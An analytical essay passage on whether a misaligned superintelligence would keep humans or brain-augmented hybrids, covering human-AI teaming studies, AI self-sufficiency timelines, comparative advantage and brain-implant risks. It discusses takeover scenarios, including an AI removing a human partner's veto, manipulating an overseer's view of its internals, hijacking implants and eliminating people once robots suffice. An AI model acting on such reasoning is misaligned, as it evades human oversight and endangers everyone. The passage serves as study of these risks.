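Human-computer chess teams, known as centaurs, may have had a smaller advantage over computers than their reputation suggests. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Ken Regan used a stronger, later engine to judge about 850 performances by freestyle teams and a similar number by computers from the same years. Teams took 85 of the top 100 places for matching that engine's preferred move most often, but their mistakes were slightly larger on average than the computers' mistakes. These results suggest that the humans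 added a little to an already strong player. They don't show that the humans were useless, because many of the best computer results came from matches with more thinking time.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), teams of grandmasters and chess engines could beat engines alone for only about ten years after Deep Blue's victory. By the end of that period, the human's main job was often to choose between engines that recommended different moves. Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024) describes a program that now does that job. Researchers combined up to ten AI systems, each trained to play differently, and let the program switch between them when one got stuck. The combination played better than AlphaZero, the DeepMind system it was built from.

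Correspondence chess players have days for each move and may use engines. When they all have very strong engines, a person has little room to make a difference. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, writes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) that "everything has changed" with the newest engines. In that championship, nobody except the player who finished last won or lost more than two games, according to a US Chess forum thread, *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*.

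*Modeling the Centaur* reports a more hopeful result from pairing Leela, a superhuman chess engine, with Maia, a program trained to imitate human players. In principle, a team that always knew which of the two to trust could play considerably better than Leela alone, so a superhuman player can still have weaknesses that human-like judgement would make up for. But a chess expert could identify only a small share of the positions where Maia's move was better, and adding more expertise soon stopped helping. The "human" in the experiment was also software, so an AI that found human judgement useful might be able to imitate it without keeping any humans.

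*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* argues that as machines improve, the human contribution can move to a different part of the work instead of disappearing. This happened in chess, where people went from planning to choosing between engines, until machines learned to do that too. Most of life lacks chess's fixed rules and clear winner, so people might remain useful for longer elsewhere. But Astral Codex Ten argues that if there is a similar ten-year period in which cyborgs outperform AIs, it will probably end before anyone can build a real merger.

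### Experiments with people and AI

Studies of human-AI teams often report that AI makes people better at their work. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls this human augmentation and reserves "synergy" for cases where the team outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone. Only synergy is relevant to whether an AI would want a human partner.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences in standard deviations so that results on different tasks could be compared. On average, human-AI teams did 0.64 better than humans alone but 0.23 worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. Teams did 0.46 better than the human when the human alone outperformed the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI when the AI alone outperformed the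 human.

In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, people used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for two tasks. They did better than the AI alone at identifying birds, but worse than it at spotting fake hotel reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine.

The same team's newer analysis, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers generative AI. AI agents found and read the studies, extracting 1,955 results from 420 papers. Human-AI teams did 0.53 better than people alone. In the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, the teams did 0.35 worse than the better of the people or the AI alone. The experiments varied widely and the human checks on the agents' work were small, but the studies hardly overlap with those in the earlier analysis and show the same pattern.

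*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) reports an experiment in which doctors using GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnosis, barely above the 74% scored by doctors without it and well below the 92% that GPT-4 scored alone.

The table below compares that result with three others. The last column gives the team's score minus the AI's score, which is how much the human adds before subtracting any upkeep.

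| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | What people added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +17 points |
| Answering questions | Just over a third | About 75% | 81.7% | About +7 points |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | −4 points |
| Diagnosing patients | 74% | 92% | 76% | −16 points |

The question-answering result, from *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), is the best recent evidence that the human part would add something. People who could answer only about a third of the questions still improved on the best AI in their team, mostly by choosing well between two AI answers. Only 7.7% of the final answers differed from both. This suggests that a person who knows less than an AI can still be useful to it if they can sometimes tell when it is wrong.

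Teams might also do better with practice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that most experiments gave people little chance to learn in which cases the AI was reliable. Tentative evidence suggests that teams did somewhat better when people found out whether their answers had been right. In the 2026 analysis, teams also did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but the analysis can't show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

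The negative results probably understate how useful people could be to a misaligned AI. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the human made the final decision after hearing from the AI, so people could overrule correct answers. A misaligned AI is unlikely to give its human part a veto. It could use human advice when that helped and ignore it otherwise, so bad advice would do little harm. The losses in these experiments show that people are poor at supervising machines that outperform them, but people may still know things those machines could use.

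In another respect, the experiments overstate what a human would add. None of them accounts for the resources needed to keep a person alive, and the AIs they tested were far weaker than a superintelligence. When Musk first proposed merging, an article in The Conversation noted that changing a picture by less than 1% could make a machine mistake a person for a bicycle, an error a human might catch. But it said there might be less reason to include people as the technology improved. A superintelligence could also have blind spots, and a mind with different ones might be a useful check on it. But the superintelligence could instead build several different machine minds to check each other, as the chess researchers did.

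### What a brain does with 20 watts

Living tissue has a clear advantage in energy use. The brain runs on 20 watts, while a single high-end AI chip can draw 700, and large AI systems use many thousands of these chips. If the AI were short of energy, discarding such an efficient computer might seem wasteful.

However, a living person's brain needs a body, and the body needs food. If crops turn about 1% of sunlight into food, supplying the body's 100 watts takes 10,000 watts of sunlight. Solar panels that convert 20% of that sunlight would produce 2,000 watts of electricity, enough for nearly three of those chips. So the person would have to be more useful to the AI than about three chips, even without counting medical care or the power used by the person's machine parts. Nobody knows how many chips it would take to match a human mind. Today it could be many more than three, but better chips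 and software would lower the number, while the body's needs would stay much the same. The AI could reduce the sunlight needed to feed a person by making food more efficiently than crops do.

Efficient neurons also don't have to be inside a person. In 2022, researchers led by the Australian company Cortical Labs published an experiment in which about 800,000 human or mouse neurons, grown on a chip with electrodes, got better at a simple version of the video game Pong. The brain tissue that Kitamura wants to add to people could presumably be used in a computer instead. If living neurons turned out to be excellent components, an AI would have a reason to grow them, but not to keep whole people unless what an adult brain has learned over decades were valuable and hard to copy.

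Mixed systems often beat uniform ones, which some people cite as a reason to doubt that competition would eliminate human-machine hybrids. AI developers, for example, run their models on graphics chips and the surrounding software on ordinary processors, because each does some things better. This example rebuts the claim that uniform machines must always win. But the ordinary processor stays in the system because it contributes more than it uses up, and the example doesn't show that a human brain would do the same.

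Another reply is that AIs might want to know what it feels like to be a human or a squirrel, and that connecting to a living brain might be easier than recreating the experience in silicon. The person would then be valuable for the experience itself, even without making the machine faster or more productive. People with suitable implants would have an advantage over people without them, at least until the AI could fit implants to anyone. But there is no evidence that a misaligned AI would want such experiences, and very few goals require them, whereas many require energy and computers. An AI that did want them might also need only a few people, and might have no reason to let them choose what to experience.

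### Kept, like the mitochondrion

Evolution offers a precedent for keeping a weaker partner. Well over a billion years ago, two microbes formed a partnership that became the complex kind of cell that makes up animals and plants. One partner gave rise to the nucleus, which holds most of the cell's genes and regulates the rest of the cell. The other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy. It lost most of its genes and can no longer live independently, but its descendants are in almost every cell of the human body.

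The biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg argued in 2025 that humans and AI might combine into a single "evolutionary individual". People could supply reproduction and energy while AI acted as the informational hub, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025). Hochberg called such a change "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since many of life's great transitions involved a loss of autonomy. But Rainey writes in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026) that humans could find themselves "relegated to an essential but subordinate role", and that having created AI would not protect them.

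For natural selection to produce such an individual, human-AI pairs would have to reproduce as pairs. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, proposes that this could happen simply by copying the parents' AI programs onto a device for each child at birth. Pairs that did well would leave more descendants, and over generations the partners could come to depend on each other. None of this requires an implant, so if the process protected people, it would protect anyone who lived closely enough with AI, not only people with electrodes in their brains.

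The process would also be slow because it depends on human generations, and a superintelligence might take over far sooner. Even without a takeover, the outcome is uncertain. *Cognition spaces* (2026) cautions that humans and AI can shape each other's development without forming a stable larger individual. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025), Rainey and Hochberg themselves find it hard to predict whether such a transition would be adaptive.

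The comparison with mitochondria is weakest on why they survived. Cells kept them because they did work that cells needed and couldn't easily get done another way. An AI with its own power stations would not need people for energy, since people consume far more than they supply. It would care about human reproduction only if it already had some use for humans. Cells also routinely destroy individual mitochondria that work badly, and an AI could likewise keep the human species without any particular person being safe.

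At least one complex organism has lost its mitochondria entirely. In 2016, biologists reported that *Monocercomonoides*, a microbe from the gut of a chinchilla, has none, although its ancestors did. It lives where there is little oxygen and gets its energy without them. Its ancestors had also picked up bacterial genes that took over another essential job of mitochondria, helping to build certain proteins. After that, the cell no longer needed mitochondria.

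## Would it need human workers, and for how long?

An AI that had no use for human brains might still need people for manual labor. It could design a better chip than any engineer, but somebody would have to mine the quartz, run the furnaces and repair the power lines. Until machines can do all of that, an AI that killed everyone would soon lose its electricity.

### What an AI needs to survive on its own

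In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, names the point at which AIs would stop depending on human workers. A self-sufficient AI population could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The definition covers the AIs' software, the chips they run on, the factories that make those chips, the power stations that supply them, and the robots that keep everything working.

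In the essay, first published in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes the work this would involve. Just to keep running, the AIs would have to repair and eventually replace their power supply, chips and buildings. They could grow for a while by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same hardware. To grow further, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build more power stations. Over longer periods, they would need substitutes for materials that ran short and protection against hazards such as geomagnetic storms, which are caused by the Sun and can bring down power grids.

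Even an AI capable of running power stations would depend on human workers for as long as humans still ran them. Cotra expects companies to hand this work over to AI quickly because automation would be profitable, and she doubts that regulation or habit would delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years.

AIs might take over the world before they were self-sufficient. They could control people who still did essential physical work, and trick or force them into building whatever was missing. But an AI that wanted to survive would have to be self-sufficient before it killed the last humans.

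An AI could depend completely on human labour and still have no use for most humans. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a discussion for *Asterisk* magazine, Cotra and Lee considered how many people today's AI systems depend on, and Cotra guessed tens of millions. Even 80 million would be only about 1% of humanity, although those workers would also need people to feed them and treat their illnesses.

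### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, and possible within five. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

Lee's doubts come largely from writing about robots. Six years before the discussion, he went to see Starship's wheeled delivery robots, which carried lunch around a university at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Starship has grown a great deal since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. The robots needed no major invention, so Lee suspects the reason is some mixture of repairs, human assistance and thin profits, though he can't say exactly.

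Lee expects humanoid robots to be much harder. A human hand has a great many touch sensors, can pick something up without crushing it, and heals after a cut. A human body can work for decades, whereas a prototype robot might run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days. He thinks that even after somebody builds a prototype with all the abilities of a human worker, it would take 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion cheap, reliable copies.

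Cotra thinks the main problem with robots is their control software, not their bodies. If she is right, better AI could make existing robots useful very quickly. She also thinks an AI might do without conventional robots by directing people in laboratories to develop tiny self-copying machines based on biology. Lee agrees that a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find some solution, but says developing these machines might take decades.

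They also disagree about tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, it could take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know which settings keep a particular machine working. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI on much of this knowledge, because replacing those workers is profitable, and that more capable AIs could work out the rest by trial and error.

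Lee's evidence comes from companies that had to satisfy customers, investors and regulators. After a takeover, a superintelligence could ignore all three and direct the whole economy towards building robots, which favours an estimate closer to Cotra's. But it would still have to build factories and find out which parts wear out, and its intelligence would speed up some of this work more than the rest.

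### Robots in late 2026

Factories had a record five million industrial robots in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. They installed more than 600,000 new ones that year. Lee points out that a robot bolted to the floor may do 90% of a job more cheaply than a humanoid could, as long as a person puts the box of parts next to it. He expects companies to automate 95–99% of many jobs and hire people for the rest. Automation could therefore grow enormously while AI still depends on humans.

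Humanoids could fill those gaps, but so far few do useful work. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, with production doubling every six months. *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) reports that shipments passed 22,000 in the first half of 2026. By the end of September the year's total was above 38,000, according to Counterpoint Research figures on the trade site HumanoidMegaHub. Theme parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the recent growth.

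According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), the founder of the robot-hand maker LinkerBot estimated that customers installed about 20,000 humanoid robots in 2025 but that only a few thousand were working. Agility Robotics, which has been selling humanoids for longer than its competitors, sold no robots in the first half of 2026 and reported revenue of $174,362.

Denain and Rivière also estimate how many humanoids factories could build if robots suddenly became good enough to do most manual work. If demand jumped at the end of 2027, they think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually more than two years in the West. The scarcest parts are reducers, precision gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. A humanoid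 needs 20 to 40 of them, and the world currently makes enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if none went to other uses.

Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 40,000 people to build the factories and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run them, not counting miners and parts suppliers. At that rate, reaching the 100 million robots that Lee mentions would take ten years, or between three and four if production doubled annually. Denain and Rivière assume ordinary human managers and leave out robots that build more robots. A superintelligence would presumably manage the work better and use robots to build others, but it would still need human workers at the start.

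### People as hands

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2023, Shulman described how an AI might use people during this period. He said that once AI could do the thinking, hands would probably be the scarcest thing it needed. Even factory workers spend much of their time looking at things and deciding what to do. If an AI took over that part, a person with no training could wear a smartphone on a headset and follow the AI's instructions. Billions of smartphones already have the cameras, microphones and speakers for this.

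The AI could then move people out of offices and into construction and manufacturing. Shulman thinks this could increase the supply of manual labour in a rich country about tenfold, and make workers in poor countries five or ten times as productive. Human labour would become more valuable at first, but the workers would be building robots. Shulman expects human physical labour to lose its value once there are about as many robots as people, since robots can work day and night.

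Shulman thinks this could happen quickly. The car industry makes more than 60 million vehicles a year, and the same mass of machinery would be enough for a billion human-sized robots. That is at least a hundred times as many as Denain and Rivière think plausible by the end of 2030. Much of the gap arises because Shulman starts from the total weight of machinery, while Denain and Rivière look at individual parts, including gears that few car factories could make without new equipment. A superintelligence might redesign the robots to use fewer of those gears, so this limit may not last long.

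Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, expects superintelligent systems to create a robot economy within months, according to Rodriguez's summary of an interview with him. He thinks unskilled workers may take instructions over their phones in the meantime. Similarly, Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, said in 2025 that the "really scary future" is one in which AI can do everything except physical work, as Al-Sibai reports in *Anthropic Researchers Warn That Humans Could End Up Being “Meat Robots”*. People would wear earphones and glasses, and an AI would watch through cameras and tell them what to do. Bricken's colleague Sholto Douglas added that AIs wouldn't necessarily want this.

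Lee thinks such a society could be possible a decade or more before robots can replace people, though he hopes nobody would accept it. Cotra suggested a thousand unskilled people might be enough to support an AI population, but Lee thinks it would take tens of millions because the work is spread around the world. For example, if a mine in Chile needs a person for the last 1% of a job, that person has to be there.

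### What an implant would add to an earpiece

An earpiece and a camera already give the AI most of what it needs to direct a worker, because it can see what the worker sees and explain the next step out loud. It can give the same equipment to almost anyone and replace a broken headset within minutes, whereas a brain implant would require surgery on every worker.

A more advanced implant might help with skills that are hard to put into words. If the AI could sense how hard a worker's fingers were pressing, or send the worker a sensation instead of a sentence, the two might do delicate repairs more quickly. But gloves with pressure sensors could provide some of the same information. An implant might also let the AI control a worker who doesn't want to cooperate, though that raises separate questions.

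Current implants mostly let people with paralysis control a computer without using their hands, but the AI would already have computers and would want workers for their hands. If human hands are valuable because they are sensitive, durable and able to heal, replacing them with mechanical ones gives up that advantage. The AI might therefore prefer a worker with natural hands and a cheap headset to most kinds of augmented human.

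An implant that recorded a skilled technician's know-how could even shorten the time the technician was useful. The AI would need the technician only until it had learned the skill, and the implant would help it learn faster.

### When work doesn't pay for food

Self-sufficiency would end the AI's need for people, but people might still be useful to it. In a later post for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines "adequacy" as the point at which machines can barely keep an industry going by themselves, though losing all the human workers would still be catastrophic for output. At "supremacy", which chess has already reached, output would rise if the humans left, because managing and feeding them would take more than they contributed. Between the two points, an AI would still get more done with human help.

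Some people hope that comparative advantage would always let humans earn a living. Under this principle, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, as long as they differ in how much of one good they give up to produce another.

Suppose a robot can either make 100 circuit boards or clean 20 solar panels in a day, while a person can make one board or clean two panels. The table adds a better robot that becomes available later.

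| Worker | Boards per day | Or panels per day | Boards given up per panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Early robot | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Better robot | 100 | 100 | 1 |

The early robot is better at both jobs, but it could make five boards in the time it takes to clean one panel. If the AI pays the person three boards per panel, the person can earn six boards a day by cleaning two panels, instead of making one board. The robot can use the time this frees to make ten more boards, so the AI gains four after paying the person. The person can live on these wages if their food, shelter and medicine are worth four boards a day.

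Now the AI replaces the early robot with the better one. The better robot makes only one fewer board for each panel it cleans, so the AI would never pay more than two boards for the person's day. At a price of three-quarters of a board per panel, the person earns 1.5 boards, which is still more than one, and the AI gains half a board. Both sides benefit from trading, as the theory predicts, but the person needs four boards a day to stay alive.

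Machine parts could help for a while. If they allowed the person to clean six panels a day, the AI might pay up to six boards: four for the person's upkeep and up to two for maintaining the parts. But once a robot could clean more than 150 panels a day, six panels would be worth less than four boards, and the person would again earn too little to cover their upkeep, even if the parts needed no maintenance. Upkeep might also become more expensive as the AI found more productive uses for the land and energy that support people.

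This happened to horses in Britain, which had 3.25 million of them working in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924, according to the economic historian Gregory Clark in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007). Their numbers had kept growing long after the railways arrived, because trains could not plough fields or deliver goods to people's doors. Then engines became able to do those jobs too. Clark points out that there was always some wage at which the horses could have stayed in work, but it was too low to pay for their feed.

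People, unlike horses, can own property and vote, and governments can support those who cannot earn a living. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman says he isn't worried about people becoming poor when AI takes their jobs. If the economy grew a hundredfold and governments redistributed the same share of output as they do now, people would be far richer. But whoever is in charge would have to want to share, and a misaligned AI might not.

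### Why we don't trade with ants

*We don't trade with ants* (Grace, 2023) disputes a common argument that a superintelligence wouldn't trade with humans, just as humans don't trade with ants. Grace argues that this comparison mistakes why humans don't, since ants could do plenty of work that people would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, keeping other insects away from crops and looking for leaks inside walls. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, which would be about $3 worth of sugar. Grace estimates that for $5 a day they could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean, whereas a human cleaner in the United States might charge $35 an hour.

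People can't force ants to work for them, and killing the ants would yield little more than dirt and crumbs. Grace thinks we don't trade with ants because we can't tell them what we want or what we would give them in return. They may also lack the memory to keep a promise for five minutes. If we could tell them even something as simple as that we would put a plate of honey in the garden if they left the house, both sides would benefit.

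A superintelligence could talk to people without a brain interface. Some of its ideas might be beyond human understanding, but Grace argues that useful trade doesn't require the weaker party to share all the stronger party's concepts. People could follow spoken instructions for most jobs the AI might offer. An interface would improve communication for trade only if the work involved something people could understand but not through words, pictures or demonstration. It might also let the AI check whether a person intended to keep a promise, though the person would have no similar way to check the AI's promises.

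Grace concedes that ants can do many things humans can't, while humans might eventually have no such abilities to offer an AI. She doesn't think this has to happen as soon as AI becomes very powerful, so people might remain useful for some niche tasks for a while. She adds that even an unskilled creature can be useful by moving out of the way. That would give the AI a reason to warn people before building something, but only if they still had somewhere to go.

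### Replacing the people it trades with

Comparative advantage explains why trading can be better than not trading, but not whether it is better than taking the other party's land and using it for something else. European colonists in North America profited from the fur trade with Native Americans but still took their land.

An AI could also replace its trading partners. In the example, cleaning panels takes robot time away from making boards only because there aren't enough robots. If the AI can build another robot with the resources that support a person, the person is worth keeping for their work only if they do more than that robot would. The same condition applies to the human part of a hybrid.

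Shulman expects advanced robots to pay for themselves in well under a year. He puts humanity's energy use at about 10 trillion watts, or more than 1,000 watts per person. A human body runs on about 100 watts. If an AI could make robots as efficient as human bodies, the energy one person now uses would power about a dozen of them. Nobody has built such a robot, and people could live on much less energy than they use today. But to keep a person as a worker, the AI would still have to value that person's work more than the work of several tireless machines.

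Killing people also takes effort, and it would be risky while they could still fight back or sabotage equipment. An AI that needed to keep a mine running might find it much easier to pay the miners than to kill them. Once it had enough robots to run the mine and put down any resistance, this reason for keeping the miners alive would become much weaker.

### Caretakers and backups

An AI with excellent robots might still keep a few people in case all the robots failed. A severe solar storm or malware could disable many machines at once without harming a human body. People heal, reproduce without factories and can live on plants. They might be able to restart a power station and bring the AI back.

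This argument only requires that people can keep working when the robots stop, even if they are no better than robots at anything in normal times. A small settlement would use very little of the AI's resources, so even a tiny chance of needing it might make it worth keeping.

But people might not be able to do the job. Lee's doubts about restarting the chip factories without their workers also apply here, and a community that had lived for generations under an AI's care would probably have far fewer skills than the people Lee had in mind. The AI could train some of them as engineers, but it could also store spare robots underground or keep copies of itself on other planets. These backups would be easier to protect against a known danger, although an unknown one might affect them all.

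The people would also have good reasons not to turn a misaligned AI back on. It would be relying on them most when it had the least power over them. It might try to raise people loyal to it, but it would have to trust that they would stay loyal while it was off.

Augmented people would generally make worse backup workers than people who depended less on machines. An implant that needs charging would stop working soon after the power went out, and malicious software that disabled the robots might disable the implants too.

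### When the usefulness runs out

An AI could stop needing most people's labour long before it became self-sufficient. Cotra thinks one of the most important things to track is how the number of necessary workers falls from tens of millions to thousands or hundreds. An AI that needed only a thousand people would have no economic reason to spare the other eight billion. The last workers it needed would probably do awkward physical jobs in places robots couldn't reach, and few of those jobs would require a brain implant.

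If Cotra is right, even those workers could become unnecessary by the mid-2030s. Lee's median estimate would put that in the 2070s, and a superintelligence in charge of the economy might make it happen sooner than either estimate. Some people could still earn a living after that, as long as their work was worth more than their upkeep. An AI might keep a small backup population of humans for much longer, since even better robots could all fail together.

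To make people more useful as workers, augmentation would have to arrive before human labour lost its value. A real merge is still far off, so Cotra's timeline may leave little or no time for that. Lee's timeline would leave several decades, but a superintelligence that could develop much better implants in that time could probably also develop much better robot hands.

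## Would augmented humans threaten it, or be easier to control?

An AI that no longer needed human workers might still have human opponents, and people with machine parts could be the most dangerous of them. They might resist the AI or build a rival. If their brains were connected to the AI, they might also interfere with it directly, though the connection may let the AI influence them too.

### A counterweight to AI

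The fullest case for augmented people as a counterweight comes from the entrepreneur Trent McConaghy, in *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces*. He rejects the usual ways of controlling AI. He thinks a slowdown has "no actual brakes", a confined superintelligence would escape because humans are gullible, and rules added to a finished AI lead to "endless jailbreaks". He instead sees promise in a "competitive substrate", which means running human minds partly on the same kind of hardware as the AI.

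In a podcast interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 222*, McConaghy said he expected superintelligence within three to ten years, which he considered too soon for uploading but perhaps not for brain-computer interfaces. In his slides, he suggests that a silicon "co-brain" could give a person at least 100 times the storage and computing power of a brain, if the link were fast enough. He also sees a fast link as a safety measure, because it would let the brain correct the machine side constantly, much as developers train chatbots on human ratings. If the link were slow, the machine side might become far more powerful than the brain and develop different aims.

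McConaghy wants millions or billions of people to have these links. He would start with surgery-free headsets that do something people want, such as sending silent messages. He expects users to demand faster versions until they accept implants. His own figures suggest why he needs so many people. He compares one brain to a machine with the processing power of 10 million brains. If each person had a co-brain 100 times as powerful as a brain, roughly 100,000 of them would have to work together to match that machine. Processing power is a crude measure of ability, and the AI could also get more chips.

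*Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, by the pseudonymous blogger niplav, makes a similar point about supervising AI. If interfaces made people twice as good at it, the advantage would disappear once the AI became twice as capable. A faster link wouldn't remove the bottleneck in the brain itself, and a commenter on *We have to Upgrade* doubts that implants could ease it much in adults. Much of the difference in ability between people arises while the brain is developing, and an implant can't repeat that process. The plan would also need good brain extensions to arrive before superintelligence, which looks unlikely.

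Shulman raised a more basic objection in a comment that one of niplav's readers quotes. People can't be linked to a safe AI until someone has one, and anyone who had one could use it directly. McConaghy would presumably answer that the link itself keeps the co-brain safe, but that assumes a brain can correct something much more powerful than itself.

Even if the plan worked, it might not preserve partly biological people for long. McConaghy expects the market and the danger from AI to push people from a mixture of biology and silicon to a "pure silicon stack". He doesn't see this as a failure, since he mainly wants some far-future minds to descend from human ones.

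### When strength makes people a target

If McConaghy's plan began to succeed, a misaligned AI would have more reason to stop it. Somebody who sends messages with a headset is no threat to a superintelligence, but a million people who could think alongside powerful computers might be able to build a competing AI. Soares's worry that humans could create a second superintelligence would apply most to these people.

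Augmented humans would probably be in the most danger when they were strong enough to be worth removing but too weak to hit back. If they became strong enough to do the AI serious damage, it might prefer to make a deal with them. A group that grew stronger gradually would have to pass through the dangerous stage first, and an AI that saw this coming would do best to act early. A consumer product that spread to millions of people over several years would give the AI plenty of warning.

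If several AIs were competing, one might recruit augmented people as allies against the others. That could protect these people for as long as the competition lasted and their help was useful.

People without implants might be no safer than augmented people. An AI that wanted to eliminate augmented opponents quickly might use an engineered virus, which would also kill people without implants. Augmentation would then lower everyone's chances of survival.

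### A partner with a veto

niplav argues that an unaligned AI would have a reason to remove any human merged with it. If the person can interfere with the AI's actions, goals or policies, the AI can't fully maximise what it wants. Merging would therefore help only if the AI were already aligned or were not a maximiser. The argument needs four premises:

1. The person and the AI want different things.
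2. The person can interfere with what the AI does.
3. The AI is a maximiser, so it prefers any improvement in how well it expects to achieve its goal.
4. The AI would lose less by removing the person than by putting up with the interference.

Supporters of merging usually deny that the person and the AI would have different goals. Tim Urban, a writer niplav quotes, concluded that "The AI would be me." Like Musk, he compared the AI layer to the limbic system, which people experience as part of themselves. niplav replies that the limbic system isn't an optimiser with its own goals and more intelligence than the cortex. This seems right, because an AI's suggestions could feel like a person's own thoughts and still serve the AI's goals. That feeling might even make the conflict harder to notice. If merging did leave both with the person's goals, niplav's argument would fail, but everybody else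 would then face a superintelligence with one person's goals.

Whether an augmented person could interfere with the AI depends on how engineers connect them. In the Neuralink demonstration with Grok, the implant carried a request to a separate AI, which could in principle have ignored it. The person could block the AI's actions only if it had to wait for their approval, and a misaligned AI that could rewrite its own software could soon remove that requirement.

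The AI could also leave the veto in place and make sure the person never wanted to use it. niplav imagines a person using software to inspect an AI's inner workings. An AI that understood both the software and human psychology could arrange those workings so that the person saw something manipulative, such as signs that it was suffering from being confined. A human veto is most likely to work early on, while developers can still enforce it from outside, but an AI that killed its human partner then would show the developers that it was dangerous.

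niplav assumes that the AI is a maximiser because the mathematical descriptions of other kinds of agent are unsatisfactory. That is a reason to use maximisers in theory, not evidence that real AIs will be maximisers. An AI that was content to do well enough might put up with some interference. Still, most AIs with open-ended goals would rather not have a human overrule them, and the argument needs strict maximisation only when interference is very unlikely or would do little harm.

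An AI that cared only about its own goal would have a reason to remove the person if:

chance of interference × loss from interference > the person's net contribution + what removal takes

A person's net contribution is what they add beyond their upkeep. An AI that expected to control much of the universe could lose an enormous amount if a person interfered. Greenblatt estimated that keeping people alive would take less than a billionth of such an AI's resources. If a merged person had a one-in-a-million chance of wrecking all its plans, the expected loss would be more than 1,000 times that share. An AI that cared just enough about people to build shelters for them might therefore refuse to leave that person connected.

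But the AI could disconnect the person without killing them, unless they couldn't survive without the machine. Elsewhere in the essay, niplav makes the weaker and more plausible claim that the AI would be under pressure to remove the human's ability to change its policy. A disconnected person would be about as dangerous as an ordinary human, apart from anything they had learned about the AI. niplav's argument is therefore a strong reason to expect a misaligned AI to end a merger, but a weak reason to expect it to kill the person.

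### An opening into the brain

A misaligned AI might prefer to use the connection. niplav warns that an AI that could write signals into a person's nervous system might hijack the person and have them start more copies of it on better computers, or get it access to factories. Limiting the device to a few brain regions might not be enough, because brain regions aren't isolated from one another. Humans also evolved around attempts to manipulate them through speech, but not around attacks on their neurons. A device that only reads the brain would avoid this danger, although the AI could still use it to learn about human psychology faster.

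AI already has a role in these devices. MIT's *Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026) attributes a growing share of advances in neurotechnology to AI's ability to decode brain activity in real time. The essay warns that without care "we could forfeit sovereignty over the mind". If a hostile AI were already the program running an implant, it might not need to break in to misuse it.

Rafferty (2021) argues that brain-computer interfaces could help a totalitarian government last indefinitely. Internal opposition is one of the main dangers to a dictatorship, and ordinary surveillance can miss people who hide their opinions. Devices that read the brain might expose them, and devices that stimulate it might punish disloyal thoughts as they occurred or change what people felt. Rafferty expects companies to record users' brain activity to improve their products, and governments could then demand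 the data.

This argument doesn't apply to every device, and Rafferty excludes cochlear implants. It also requires technology that doesn't exist. Researchers have detected positive and negative emotions in brain activity, and signs that somebody recognises an object, but reading a person's opinion of the government would be much harder. Most people would also need to have the implants, because otherwise dissenters could go without them.

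A misaligned AI would have less use for this kind of control than a dictator, who needs people to rule over and to do the work. But while the AI depended on human workers, implants might help it find and stop saboteurs. If a government already controlled its population this way, the AI might only need to take over the computers that ran the system.

An even worse possibility is that somebody uses implants to turn people into components of a machine. Whoever designs and installs a two-way implant decides which parts of the brain it reads from and writes to, so similar hardware could let people join their minds by choice or make them unable to disobey. If brains could do something valuable that machines couldn't do efficiently, a dictator would have an economic and military reason to connect prisoners to the state's AI, and a misaligned AI would have the same reason to connect people to itself.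 The better the human part of a hybrid was at its job, the more reason the AI would have to keep the person alive and prevent them from leaving.

### Steering rats and pigeons

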